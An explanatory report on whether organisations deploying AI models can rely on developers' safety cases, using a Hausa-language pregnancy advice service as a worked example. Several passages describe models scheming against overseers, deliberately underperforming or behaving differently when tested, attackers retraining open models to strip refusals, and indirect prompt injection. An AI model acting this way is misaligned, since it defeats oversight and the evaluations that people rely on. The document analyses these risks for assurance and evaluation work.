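# Can deployers who cannot test an AI model rely on the developer's safety case?

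## What a safety case is, and who has to take it on trust

A safety case is an organised argument, backed by test results and other evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, and since about 2024 governments, researchers and the companies that train the most capable AI models have been working out how to apply it to AI. The usual readers are a company's own leadership or a regulator. But most organisations that deploy an AI model did not train it. A clinic, ministry, charity or small firm can rarely repeat the developer's tests, so it has to read what the developer has published about the model's safety and decide how much of that holds for its own service.

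### Claim, argument and evidence

In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, an explainer from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Buhl, Hilton and colleagues say that showing a system is safe takes a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. The argument, which is easy to overlook, usually breaks the main claim into smaller claims that together imply it, and ties each to test results, expert judgement or some other observation. The writer bears the burden of proof, so a reader should assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

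*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite carrying a neural network that spots wildfires and alerts a ground station. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the designers require the service to locate each fire to within 200 metres, raise the alarm within three hours of its start, and identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures "within the area of interest". Suppose the service meets these requirements in tests on images of that area. The claim is then that the service meets the requirements there, the evidence is the test results, and the argument is that a service this accurate and quick keeps the risk of a missed fire tolerably low.

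If the claim left out the words "within the area of interest", the same test results would no longer support it, because nobody has tried the network over other vegetation or in other cloud conditions. The operating context (the software, hardware, language, users, uses and surrounding services in which a system runs) is therefore part of the claim. The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which AISI adopted for its own research programme, requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

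*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the context under a separate heading, "scope", alongside objectives, arguments and evidence. Under that heading, a developer should specify the system, how people will get access to it, which later changes would require a new case, and any time limit. The developer should also list uses that the case does not cover, such as medical diagnosis.

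### From reactors to language models

British industries mostly adopted safety cases after disasters. According to Habli and colleagues, the nuclear industry did so in response to the Windscale fire of 1957, offshore oil and gas after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Regulators had previously written detailed rules and checked compliance. Now they set a goal, and the organisation that builds or runs the system has to argue that the system meets it.

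Safety cases have a mixed record. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries have adopted the method because it looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

In 2024 AISI began sketching safety cases for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each included some form of safety case in their plans for more capable models, and developers have since published a few. In the early ones, developers mostly argue that the model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm, even if it tried. Buhl and colleagues call this an inability argument.

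Safety engineers have some objections to how AI developers have borrowed the safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that frontier developers tend to write the case at the end, to justify releasing a finished model. In established practice, the case starts with the design and is maintained until the system is retired. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only one step in the argument. AISI also acknowledges in its explainer that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. One of the open problems it lists is how far arguments and evaluations generalise, which an organisation relying on a developer's safety case needs to know.

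### What a developer usually publishes instead

Evaluation results and system cards are often mistaken for safety cases. An evaluation result is the score a particular model got on a particular test. A system card is a developer's published report on a model, including how the developer trained and evaluated it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the three separately, with system cards under documentation and safety cases under risk analysis.

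Suppose a developer's evaluation finds that its model refused 98 of 100 harmful requests in English. A system card might list this result with forty others and a description of the training. A reader still could not tell whether two failures in a hundred is tolerable, for which users, or whether the test requests resemble anything those users would send. A safety case has to answer those questions. Buhl and colleagues state explicitly that a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practice is not a safety case, because it does not explain why the information is enough.

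The distinction is blurred in practice. According to the same paper, system cards arguably make inability arguments already, but without laying out the steps. For most models, then, an outside reader has evidence and some hints of an argument, and has to reconstruct the rest of the argument.

### Deployers and what they lack

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and publishes evidence about its safety. The deployer is the organisation that offers the model to users in its own service. Buhl and colleagues also use "developer" only for those who train complete systems, but the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes any organisation that builds or adapts an AI system, which would cover a clinic that writes its own instructions for a chatbot.

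The practical difference between the two is evaluation capacity, meaning the model access, staff, native speakers, test material, money and time needed to test a model's safety. A deployer may be short of any of these.

- **Model access.** A deployer that rents a model over the internet sees what goes in and what comes out. It usually cannot inspect the model's internals or switch off the developer's filters to see what they were catching.
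- **Staff.** Someone has to design a test, run it, and know how much a difference of three points means.
- **Native speakers.** An English-speaking engineer cannot tell whether an answer in Hausa is dangerous. In a medical service the reader needs clinical training as well.
- **Test material.** Useful prompts look like the messages real users send, and a service that has not opened yet has no messages.
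- **Money and time.** Graders need paying, and the model may change before they finish.

Deployers rarely lack everything they would need to test a model. A clinic network may have no engineers but employ dozens of nurses who speak its patients' language, while many developers have no staff who do.

Developers also know things that outside testing would not easily reveal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the training data, the safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal evaluations, much of which developers do not disclose. But the developer's knowledge also has limits. The same report cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

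### The missing premise

Put formally, a deployer that relies on the developer's safety case reasons like this:

1. System S is safe enough in context C.
2. The deployer runs system S′ in context C′.
3. The differences between S and S′, and between C and C′, do not matter to safety.
4. Therefore S′ is safe enough in C′.

The developer argues for line 1, and the deployer can look up line 2. Line 4 does not follow without line 3, which often nobody has argued for. The missing argument is easy to overlook because both parties call S and S′ by the same product name.

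Reynolds (2026) explains in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that two inferences can each have good support while the chain made from them has none. For the chain to hold, the end of one inference has to match the start of the next in five respects: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period. If any of these differs, someone has to argue separately that the difference is harmless. Reynolds gives a real example from legal research, where vendors advertised their tools as free of hallucination (invented content) because they retrieved text from trusted databases. When researchers tested two of the leading products, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The databases may well have been sound, but nobody had tested the step from the database to the finished answer.

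The outcome needs particular care because "safe enough" in line 1 may not mean what the deployer means by it in line 4. In their illustrative frontier case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A clinic worries about harm to a single patient, so the developer's argument could be sound and still not address the clinic's concern.

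Habli and colleagues explain the mismatch with a distinction from *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). Upstream work covers what a general-purpose model could do anywhere, such as help someone make a weapon, while downstream work covers what can go wrong in a particular use and place. Frontier safety cases so far are nearly all upstream, and developers rarely specify an intended context for a general-purpose model. Habli and colleagues want upstream work joined to an argument about the place of use. They still see value in the upstream part, since a model that hides its behaviour during testing is a concern wherever it runs.

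In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) acted as a hypothetical robotics firm that wanted to write code with a Google DeepMind model. They tried to reuse the developer's own case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly working against its overseers. The attempt failed partly because Google DeepMind had made its claim for internal use, where it could rely on its own oversight, whereas "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". "Severe harm" also seemed to mean losses above $1 billion, far more than many customers would accept. Apart from the problems with reusing it, the case had unresolved objections. The paper adds that frontier developers do not currently give customers safety cases meant for reuse.

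Line 3 is easier to support for some claims than for others. If a developer has shown that a model lacks a dangerous skill even without filters or supervisors, a deployer that adds only a message service has little reason to fear that the skill will appear. Barrett and colleagues think such a case would be very useful to customers, though they expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models. Claims about how a model behaves are more fragile. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer, a change that a deployer would make without hesitation. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores barely changed.

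### A clinic network with two options

A network of clinics in northern Nigeria might want to use a language model to answer questions about pregnancy by phone message, in Hausa. Women would write in, often on phones they share with their families, and the service would reply without a nurse reading the answer first. Most questions would be routine, but the most important replies would be to women who mention symptoms such as heavy bleeding and need to go to a clinic at once. The network has Hausa-speaking nurses and one computer technician, but nobody on its staff has ever tested a language model.

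Option A is a hosted frontier model that runs on the developer's servers. The network sends it each message together with the network's own standing instructions. The developer has published a long system card. The network would be running something close to the system in that card, but it cannot easily tell how close. *Silent Updates* (2026) reports an attempt, covering nine AI providers, to link the model name that a customer's software receives to the version in the safety report and the content policy that governs that version. The link was incomplete for all nine. With Option A, S′ may drift from S even if the network changes nothing.

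Option B is a small open-weight model, whose internal numbers anyone can download. The technician would quantize it to 4 bits, storing those numbers at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, and install it on a computer in the network's office. Nobody could then change the model without the network knowing, and it would work without an internet connection. But S′ differs from S from the first day, since the developer may never have tested the 4-bit version, and any filters around the developer's own hosted service don't come with the download. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, documents a related gap. The vendor's claims were about a version with a private, task-specific add-on, while outside developers could ship only the general model underneath.

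Under either option, the language, users, subject, and distance to a nurse in C′ all differ greatly from anything the developer is likely to have tested.

A prototype similar to Option B already exists. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on the device. Its builders chose between two small models and rejected the more helpful one because it made confident errors about drugs and doses, and the other was roughly twice as safe in their tests. The users are trained staff, who are more likely to catch a bad answer than a pregnant woman at home. The builders still call it a research prototype. Language models did all the scoring, and clinicians had not yet reviewed the answers those models marked as dangerous.

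## When a test result holds in a new setting

Whichever option the clinic network chooses, it will run a model in a setting where the developer did not test it, so it needs to know which of the developer's results will still hold there. Statisticians call this the problem of external validity. They face it with drug trials, which take place in a few hospitals and guide prescriptions everywhere else.

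### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that most writing on the subject lists "threats", meaning things that might go wrong when a result is applied in a new setting. Researchers rarely state the assumptions that would justify applying it there, because listing threats looks prudent while stating assumptions invites criticism. Pearl and Bareinboim set out to state them. They call a causal result transportable if a researcher can work out its value in a new population from experiments on the old one and observation of the new one, without repeating the experiments.

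In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can average the trial's effects for each age group, weighted by each group's share of New York's population.

The same calculation works for a safety test. The outcome is now a harmful response, and the groups might be languages, topics or kinds of user:

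P*(harm) = Σ_z P(harm | z) × P*(z)

Here z stands for a group, P(harm | z) for the rate of harmful responses that the developer measured in that group, and P*(z) for the group's share of the deployer's messages. The answer is right only if the developer tested every group that appears in the deployment and the risk within each group is the same in testing and deployment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an unsafe rate (the share of test prompts to which it gives a response judged harmful) of 0.2% in English and 4% in Hausa. The developer's test set is 98% English and 2% Hausa, so the overall unsafe rate is

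0.98 × 0.2% + 0.02 × 4% = 0.276%.

At the clinics, 90% of messages are in Hausa and the rest in English. The same model now has an unsafe rate of

0.10 × 0.2% + 0.90 × 4% = 3.62%.

That is about 36 harmful responses in every thousand instead of 3, although nobody has changed the model and the developer measured everything correctly.

The network can do this calculation only if the developer published the two rates separately. If it knows only the total of 0.276% and the 98-to-2 mix, the Hausa rate could be anywhere from zero to 13.8%, and the rate at the clinics anywhere from 0.03% to 12.4%. Reynolds gives a real example of an average that leaves out what a later user needs. When researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the median change in a model's average score was under one percentage point, while the median change on individual questions was nearly seven.

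If the developer never tested Hausa, there is no Hausa result to reweight. The unsafe rate at the clinics is 0.02% plus 0.9 times the unknown unsafe rate in Hausa, so it lies between 0.02% and 90.02%, and more English testing cannot narrow that range. Kaur (2026) proves more generally, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, that a test with no harmful responses puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without an added assumption linking test results to deployment. The proof uses a case where all the harm comes from one kind of message, which the test set almost never contains and users almost always send.

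A small amount of Hausa testing helps little. If 2% of a 1,000-prompt test set is in Hausa, that is only 20 prompts. If the true unsafe rate in Hausa is 4%, there is a 44% chance that all 20 responses will be safe. Even then, the result only rules out unsafe rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Equal risk within a group

The assumption of equal risk within each group is usually the harder one to defend. Pearl and Bareinboim show why by changing one detail of their example. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill matters only because it goes with age. They find that skill levels differ between the two cities. If the two cities have the same age distribution but New Yorkers acquire the skill younger, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged, and reweighting it would introduce an error. If New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting.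 The recorded data can look identical in both cases, so the researchers must know what caused the difference before choosing the calculation.

"Hausa" may be a label of this sort. The developer's Hausa prompts might be translations of general English test questions, while the clinics would receive short messages about pregnancy. Suppose the 4% is an average of 1% on general questions and 7% on medical ones, in equal numbers. If all the Hausa messages at the clinics are medical, the overall rate there is about 6.3%, not 3.62%. Splitting the groups by topic as well as language corrects the calculation, but it leaves only ten medical prompts in Hausa to calculate from, and it works only for differences that someone has thought of.

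The scoring may differ too. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers chose and delivered the prompts, what threat they had in mind, and who or what scored the responses. A stricter judge therefore raises the rate even when the model is unchanged.

Sometimes there is good reason to expect a test result to hold in a new setting. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease leaves visible marks, so the test has a biological basis that few language-model tests have. The paper still calls for separate evidence before a clinic uses the system to guide referrals, because image quality, patients and what clinical information is missing vary from place to place.

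Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that nobody can assess a model's safety properties apart from the surrounding system and its context, because instructions, retrieved documents, tools and users' ways of working all shape what the model does. They conclude that developers should make conditional claims that name the context and the abilities they assume. This is milder than a literal reading of their argument, under which a test result from one setting could never be evidence about another, since every mechanism might differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives similar advice for trials with human participants. It recommends that each study state the population, task, organisation and AI set-up that its findings cover, and what further evidence would extend them.

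So a deployer can ask what each claim depends on and whether the deployment changes that. The answer varies a good deal with the kind of claim.

### The model cannot do something dangerous

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort safety arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the model reliably behaves well, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The last argument is meant for when systems are too complex for people to judge. Deployers today are more likely to encounter a developer's promise to notice and fix problems.

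In an inability argument, experts first work out how someone could use the model to do great harm. They then devise proxy tasks, which stand in for the real tasks in such a plan and which anyone carrying it out would have to be able to do. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after testers have trained it to pass them, the developer concludes that it could not do the real tasks either.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list the assumptions that this reasoning usually leaves unstated:

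- The experts thought of every relevant route to harm.
- A model that fails the proxy task must also fail the dangerous task.
- The testers drew out everything the model can do.

They think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, because the testers only have to be better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They see no way at present to justify them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route that no human considered or deliberately do badly on the test. They propose that regulators make developers publish their assumptions and defend them to outside experts.

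Neither Option A nor Option B, as the clinic network plans them, is likely to give a model a dangerous skill it lacked. The network would have to reassess the claim if it later connected the model to the web or let the model run code.

### Safeguards stop misuse

If a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent people from misusing it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical hosted assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse, filters inputs and outputs, checks identities, bans accounts and patches weaknesses every 24 hours. Hired attackers try to get past these safeguards, and the developer uses the time they need to estimate how much the assistant adds to the risk of large-scale harm.

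That estimate depends on several smaller claims. The test requests have to resemble what real misusers would ask. The hired attackers have to be more competent, on average, than the amateurs they stand in for. The safeguards in the test must be no stronger than the ones in deployment, and the developer has to keep the deployed safeguards in place.

Option A preserves most of this if the network's messages pass through the same filters. Identity checks and bans would work less well. The developer would see a single customer, the clinic network, and wouldn't know the thousands of people writing in through it. Banning that customer would close the service for everyone.

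Under Option B the claim fails, because refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the download. OpenAI warns in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two open-weight models, that some organisations will need extra safeguards to reproduce the protections built into its hosted services. Attackers can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals.

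### Harmful behaviour is rare

The reweighting formula and both of its assumptions apply directly to claims about how often a model does harm. These include claims about everyday harm to users, such as wrong medical advice.

Kaur's calculations show which of these claims a test can support even in its original setting. Suppose a developer wants less than a 5% chance that a model with a given harm rate produces no harmful responses in testing. The developer needs 299 independent prompts if the rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. If one possible harm rate is double another and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts with no harmful responses would not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. Prompts written from the same template provide less evidence than the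 same number of independent prompts, because a model tends to treat them alike.

Test prompts also differ from what people normally send. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one measure of similarity, where higher means more alike, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and 0.057 with the real queries. The sample covers ordinary use, so real attacks may well look more like the test sets. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether test results apply to misuse, but it is evidence against applying them to ordinary users.

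With Option A, the network could reuse the developer's rates if the developer broke them down by language and topic and the hosted version matched the tested one. With Option B, the network also has to show that lowering the precision did not change those rates. A small local test is worthwhile under either option, because the harms that worry a clinic most are often common enough to show up in a few hundred prompts.

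### The developer will find and fix problems

In the misuse safety case that Clymer and colleagues sketch, the developer promises to bring risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit. They call the month an arbitrary placeholder. After release, the developer keeps paying people to look for weaknesses, watches for new methods of attack, and can restrict access if necessary.

Customers of a hosted service receive these repairs automatically. This benefits the clinic network under Option A, but with two limits. The developer is watching for signs of misuse, so it would probably miss a wrong answer about bleeding given in Hausa to a woman who believes it. Each repair may also change the model after the network has checked it.

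Under Option B, nobody outside the network can repair the model. OpenAI says it cannot add protections to its open-weight models after release, or revoke access if attackers retrain them. The developer does not see the clinics' conversations, so the network itself would have to find failures, decide whether to stop the service, and install any new version.

### Do claims about catastrophic misuse carry over better?

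The type of harm a developer's claim covers may not be a reliable guide to whether a deployer needs to check it. Claims about catastrophic misuse can seem safe to take more or less on trust because they concern the model, while claims about everyday harm seem to need checking because they concern the setting.

The best evidence for this comes from tests in which developers try to make their own models dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology, with web browsing, and in computer attacks, with a coding environment. The retrained model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high capability in both areas. If OpenAI's specialists could not get the model over that threshold deliberately, the clinic's technician is unlikely to do it by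 accident.

A test result showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability can plausibly also carry over to a weaker model in the same family. OpenAI ran its adversarial tests on gpt-oss-120b, but a modest office computer could only run the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The smaller model scores lower on most tests, which is reassuring when the concern is dangerous abilities. But it also scored lower on HealthBench, which uses realistic health conversations (42.5 against 57.6), so deployers can't assume that the larger model's medical safety results apply to it.

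The objection is that testing can show what a model can do but not where its abilities end. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an evaluation in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software vulnerabilities. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, meaning the software around a model that splits up tasks and calls tools. With it, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that if a claim about a model's ability leaves out how evaluators drew that ability out, it is a claim about a test configuration.

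More computing time can have a similar effect, though not on every test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the chunks of text models read and write. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 8 percentage points, even when nobody told the models whether their answers were right. On a set of computer-security challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On HealthBench, a larger budget added almost nothing. Newer models generally reached higher scores with large budgets, so a reassuring score on a small budget may become less reliable with each generation.

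These results weaken poorly tested inability claims more than they weaken the one for gpt-oss, where the testers had already added training and tools. They also matter more for what an attacker might do than for what a clinic would do, because an attacker who wants an open-weight model can download it without going through the clinic's pregnancy advice line. Barnett and Thiergart point out that publishing the weights puts attackers in nearly the same position as the evaluators, and the evaluators cannot withdraw the model when someone invents a better scaffold. A deployer should therefore treat an inability claim as applying only as of the date it was made.

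A safety case can argue that a model is unable to help with catastrophic misuse, or that the developer's safeguards stop people from getting that help. The inability argument can still hold in a new setting, but the safeguards argument can fail as soon as a deployer downloads the model. Buhl and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working for the strongest hosted models. If they are right, assurance about catastrophe will depend increasingly on protections that the developer operates.

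For the network, an inability claim is the easiest to carry over to a new setting and among the least useful. A small model may be safe from misuse because it knows too little biology to help an attacker, but that same lack of knowledge may make its answers worse when a woman asks about bleeding.

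## Reading the developer's documents and asking for what is missing

Developers make most of their claims about a model's safety in its system card or risk report. These documents are long. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the assessment of the model's alignment, meaning whether it pursues the goals its developer intended, begins on page 90. The clinic network's technician will probably not read that far, so it helps to know what to look for.

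*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay comparing documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, suggests checking whether a reader can follow the developer's reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to some account of the remaining risk. A document that omits one of these steps may still be candid and useful, but it gives outsiders little more than a summary of the company's judgement.

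### What the documents cover

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released leading models in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, presents one model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the accompanying system card section by section.

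Developers of open-weight models differ more in how much they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) listed more than ten biological and chemical evaluations for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and none for the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The Claude evaluations filled 16 pages of the model's system card. OpenAI's August 2025 card for gpt-oss is the oldest of the four documents in the table, but it describes a model much closer to the one the network would run under Option B.

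| Model | Hazards covered | What the developer tested | What a deployer still has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful requests, teenage users, attacks on the model, health answers, invented facts, misaligned behaviour, cyber-attacks | For harmful requests, the model without the safeguards around it | How often failures happen in ordinary use |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Biological threats, cyber-attacks, autonomy, harmful requests, influence campaigns, attacks on agents | One model, released with two levels of safeguards | Which of the two releases each score describes |
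| Gemini 4 Argon | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber-attacks, manipulation, loss of control | Dangerous abilities and, separately, the safeguards against misuse | Whether results about severe harm bear on smaller harms |
| gpt-oss | Harmful requests, health answers, biology, cyber-attacks | The released model, and a version retrained to be as dangerous as possible | Which extra safeguards the service needs |

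Much of this is what Habli and colleagues call upstream work. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets the rules for the assessments in the Argon report, covers severe risks from the most powerful capabilities.

Some of the most precise figures concern hazards that a particular service may not face. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This would matter a great deal to a company whose AI agent reads email, but less to a phone line that passes on only patients' questions, where an attacker has no obvious way to insert hidden instructions.

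Section headings are little help in finding out which languages a developer tested. OpenAI has no heading about language in the Astra card's chapters on model safety, robustness or health, and neither does Google in its chapter on misuse. Results by language may still be in a table under another heading, so the quickest check is to search the file for the language's name. In the gpt-oss card, OpenAI reported scores on a translated multiple-choice exam in 14 languages, including Yoruba and Swahili but not Hausa. The exam measures knowledge, so a model could do well on it and still give dangerous advice.

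Sample sizes need similar care. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. In it, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The sample is large, but software tasks at an AI company have very little in common with messages about pregnancy.

### How to read a score

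OpenAI explains in the Astra card that its main test of harmful requests consists of difficult conversations based on real use, which it selected because its existing models were not yet handling them well. It warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic, so a deployer can't put them into the reweighting formula. The true rate is probably lower in ordinary English use, since OpenAI picked hard cases, but it could be lower or higher for Hausa messages about bleeding.

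The scores are better for comparing models within one card. OpenAI found that Astra did as well as GPT-5.6 Sol or better across all its safety evaluations. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test data over time, so it says readers should generally not compare scores from different cards directly.

Deployers also need to know what counts as a failure. These tests mainly measure the share of responses that OpenAI's safety policies do not forbid. A confident but mistaken answer about bleeding might break no policy and so count as safe. OpenAI measures the quality of health answers separately, with HealthBench, and the network would have needed to watch for corrections to those results. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench figures because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. A clinic that chose the model during the card's first 19 days would have seen the wrong figures.

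OpenAI ran the tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, such as filters, so the hosted service under Option A should do at least as well on similar requests. But it ran the tests for teenagers with its under-18 protections in place, and those apply when OpenAI knows or predicts that a user is under 18. Some of the women writing to the clinics will be 16 or 17, often using someone else's phone, and both the network and OpenAI may be unable to tell that they are under 18.

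Good test results can also mislead. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests and wrote in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider this absence alongside the failures that remain and the limits of its monitoring. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. OpenAI was writing about alignment, but Kaur's proof about clean tests also applies to medical advice.

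### Which version the document describes

Safety documents go out of date quickly. OpenAI changed the GPT-6 Astra system card on 9, 22 and 29 September. On 7 October it published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update on two related models, and on 26 October it published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, less than eleven weeks after the first card.

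Even models released together can differ. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol share a card, but OpenAI rated Astra "High" for the ability to improve AI systems and rated Sol lower, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, also covers two models, Fable and Mythos, and a refusal rate measured on one may not hold for the other.

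Information about a model may also be spread over several cards. Gemini 3.8 Flash is based on Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.5 Flash for the known limitations and acceptable uses of a robotics model. A deployer looking for forbidden uses may have to read two or three documents. The index, *Model cards*, at least shows when Google DeepMind published or last updated each card.

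Commentators can help a busy reader keep up, but they may leave out what a clinic needs. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he tried to skip whatever looked exactly as expected, which might include a result on health advice that a clinic was looking for.

### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind has published something closer to a full safety case, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Barrett and colleagues tried to reuse this case for a robotics firm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reviews it in detail. The six reviewers came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four months of one person's work in total. Google DeepMind clarified the intent of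 its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Google DeepMind's argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. Therefore it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Google DeepMind bases the first premise on published research and its own analysis of threats, and the second on the model's results on proxy tasks.

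The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method under which an argument succeeds only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They first read the paper independently and noted their concerns. Then they checked each step for defeaters, which are reasons the step might fail, and worked out for themselves how an AI model inside Google might cause severe harm. Finally, they built the best opposing arguments they could. Two of them also tried weighing the test evidence with confirmation theory, a formal account of how far evidence supports a claim. They found that this helped their thinking, but they could not use the outputs directly.

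The most serious objection is to the first premise. Google DeepMind reasons that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do the same. The reviewers found only a short paragraph supporting this, and no worked examples or data. They also offer counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, causing estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

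Neither example is conclusive, because both were accidents and the Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike case shows that one bad change can pass ordinary checks and cause enormous damage even when nobody is hiding anything, and a scheming model might need only one such change.

Other gaps concern the scope of the case. The reviewers set the $1 billion threshold themselves because Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm". They could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or whether it was only research.

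The case also had no justified period of validity. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model stays below a threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will also stay below the dangerous level. The reviewers object that some of the abilities behind stealth and situational awareness also make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase them. A result for one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, even if the testing was sound. The reviewers want the case to state what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

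Outsiders could find these gaps because Google DeepMind had published its argument and released its tests. The reviewers call its safety case more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a frontier model.

No clinic can devote four months of specialist work to one claim. But several of the gaps were found by asking simple questions that a nurse could ask about any system card: what system the developer tested, who would use it, what counts as harm and when the result expires.

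### Tests at release and evidence from earlier

The reviewers were checking an argument that relies heavily on tests of a finished model. Feakins and colleagues, who object to writing the safety case at the end, think this reliance undermines the reason for borrowing the method. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in dangerous industries, but that record doesn't support AI safety cases if they leave out the methods those industries rely on, such as identifying hazards before design begins.

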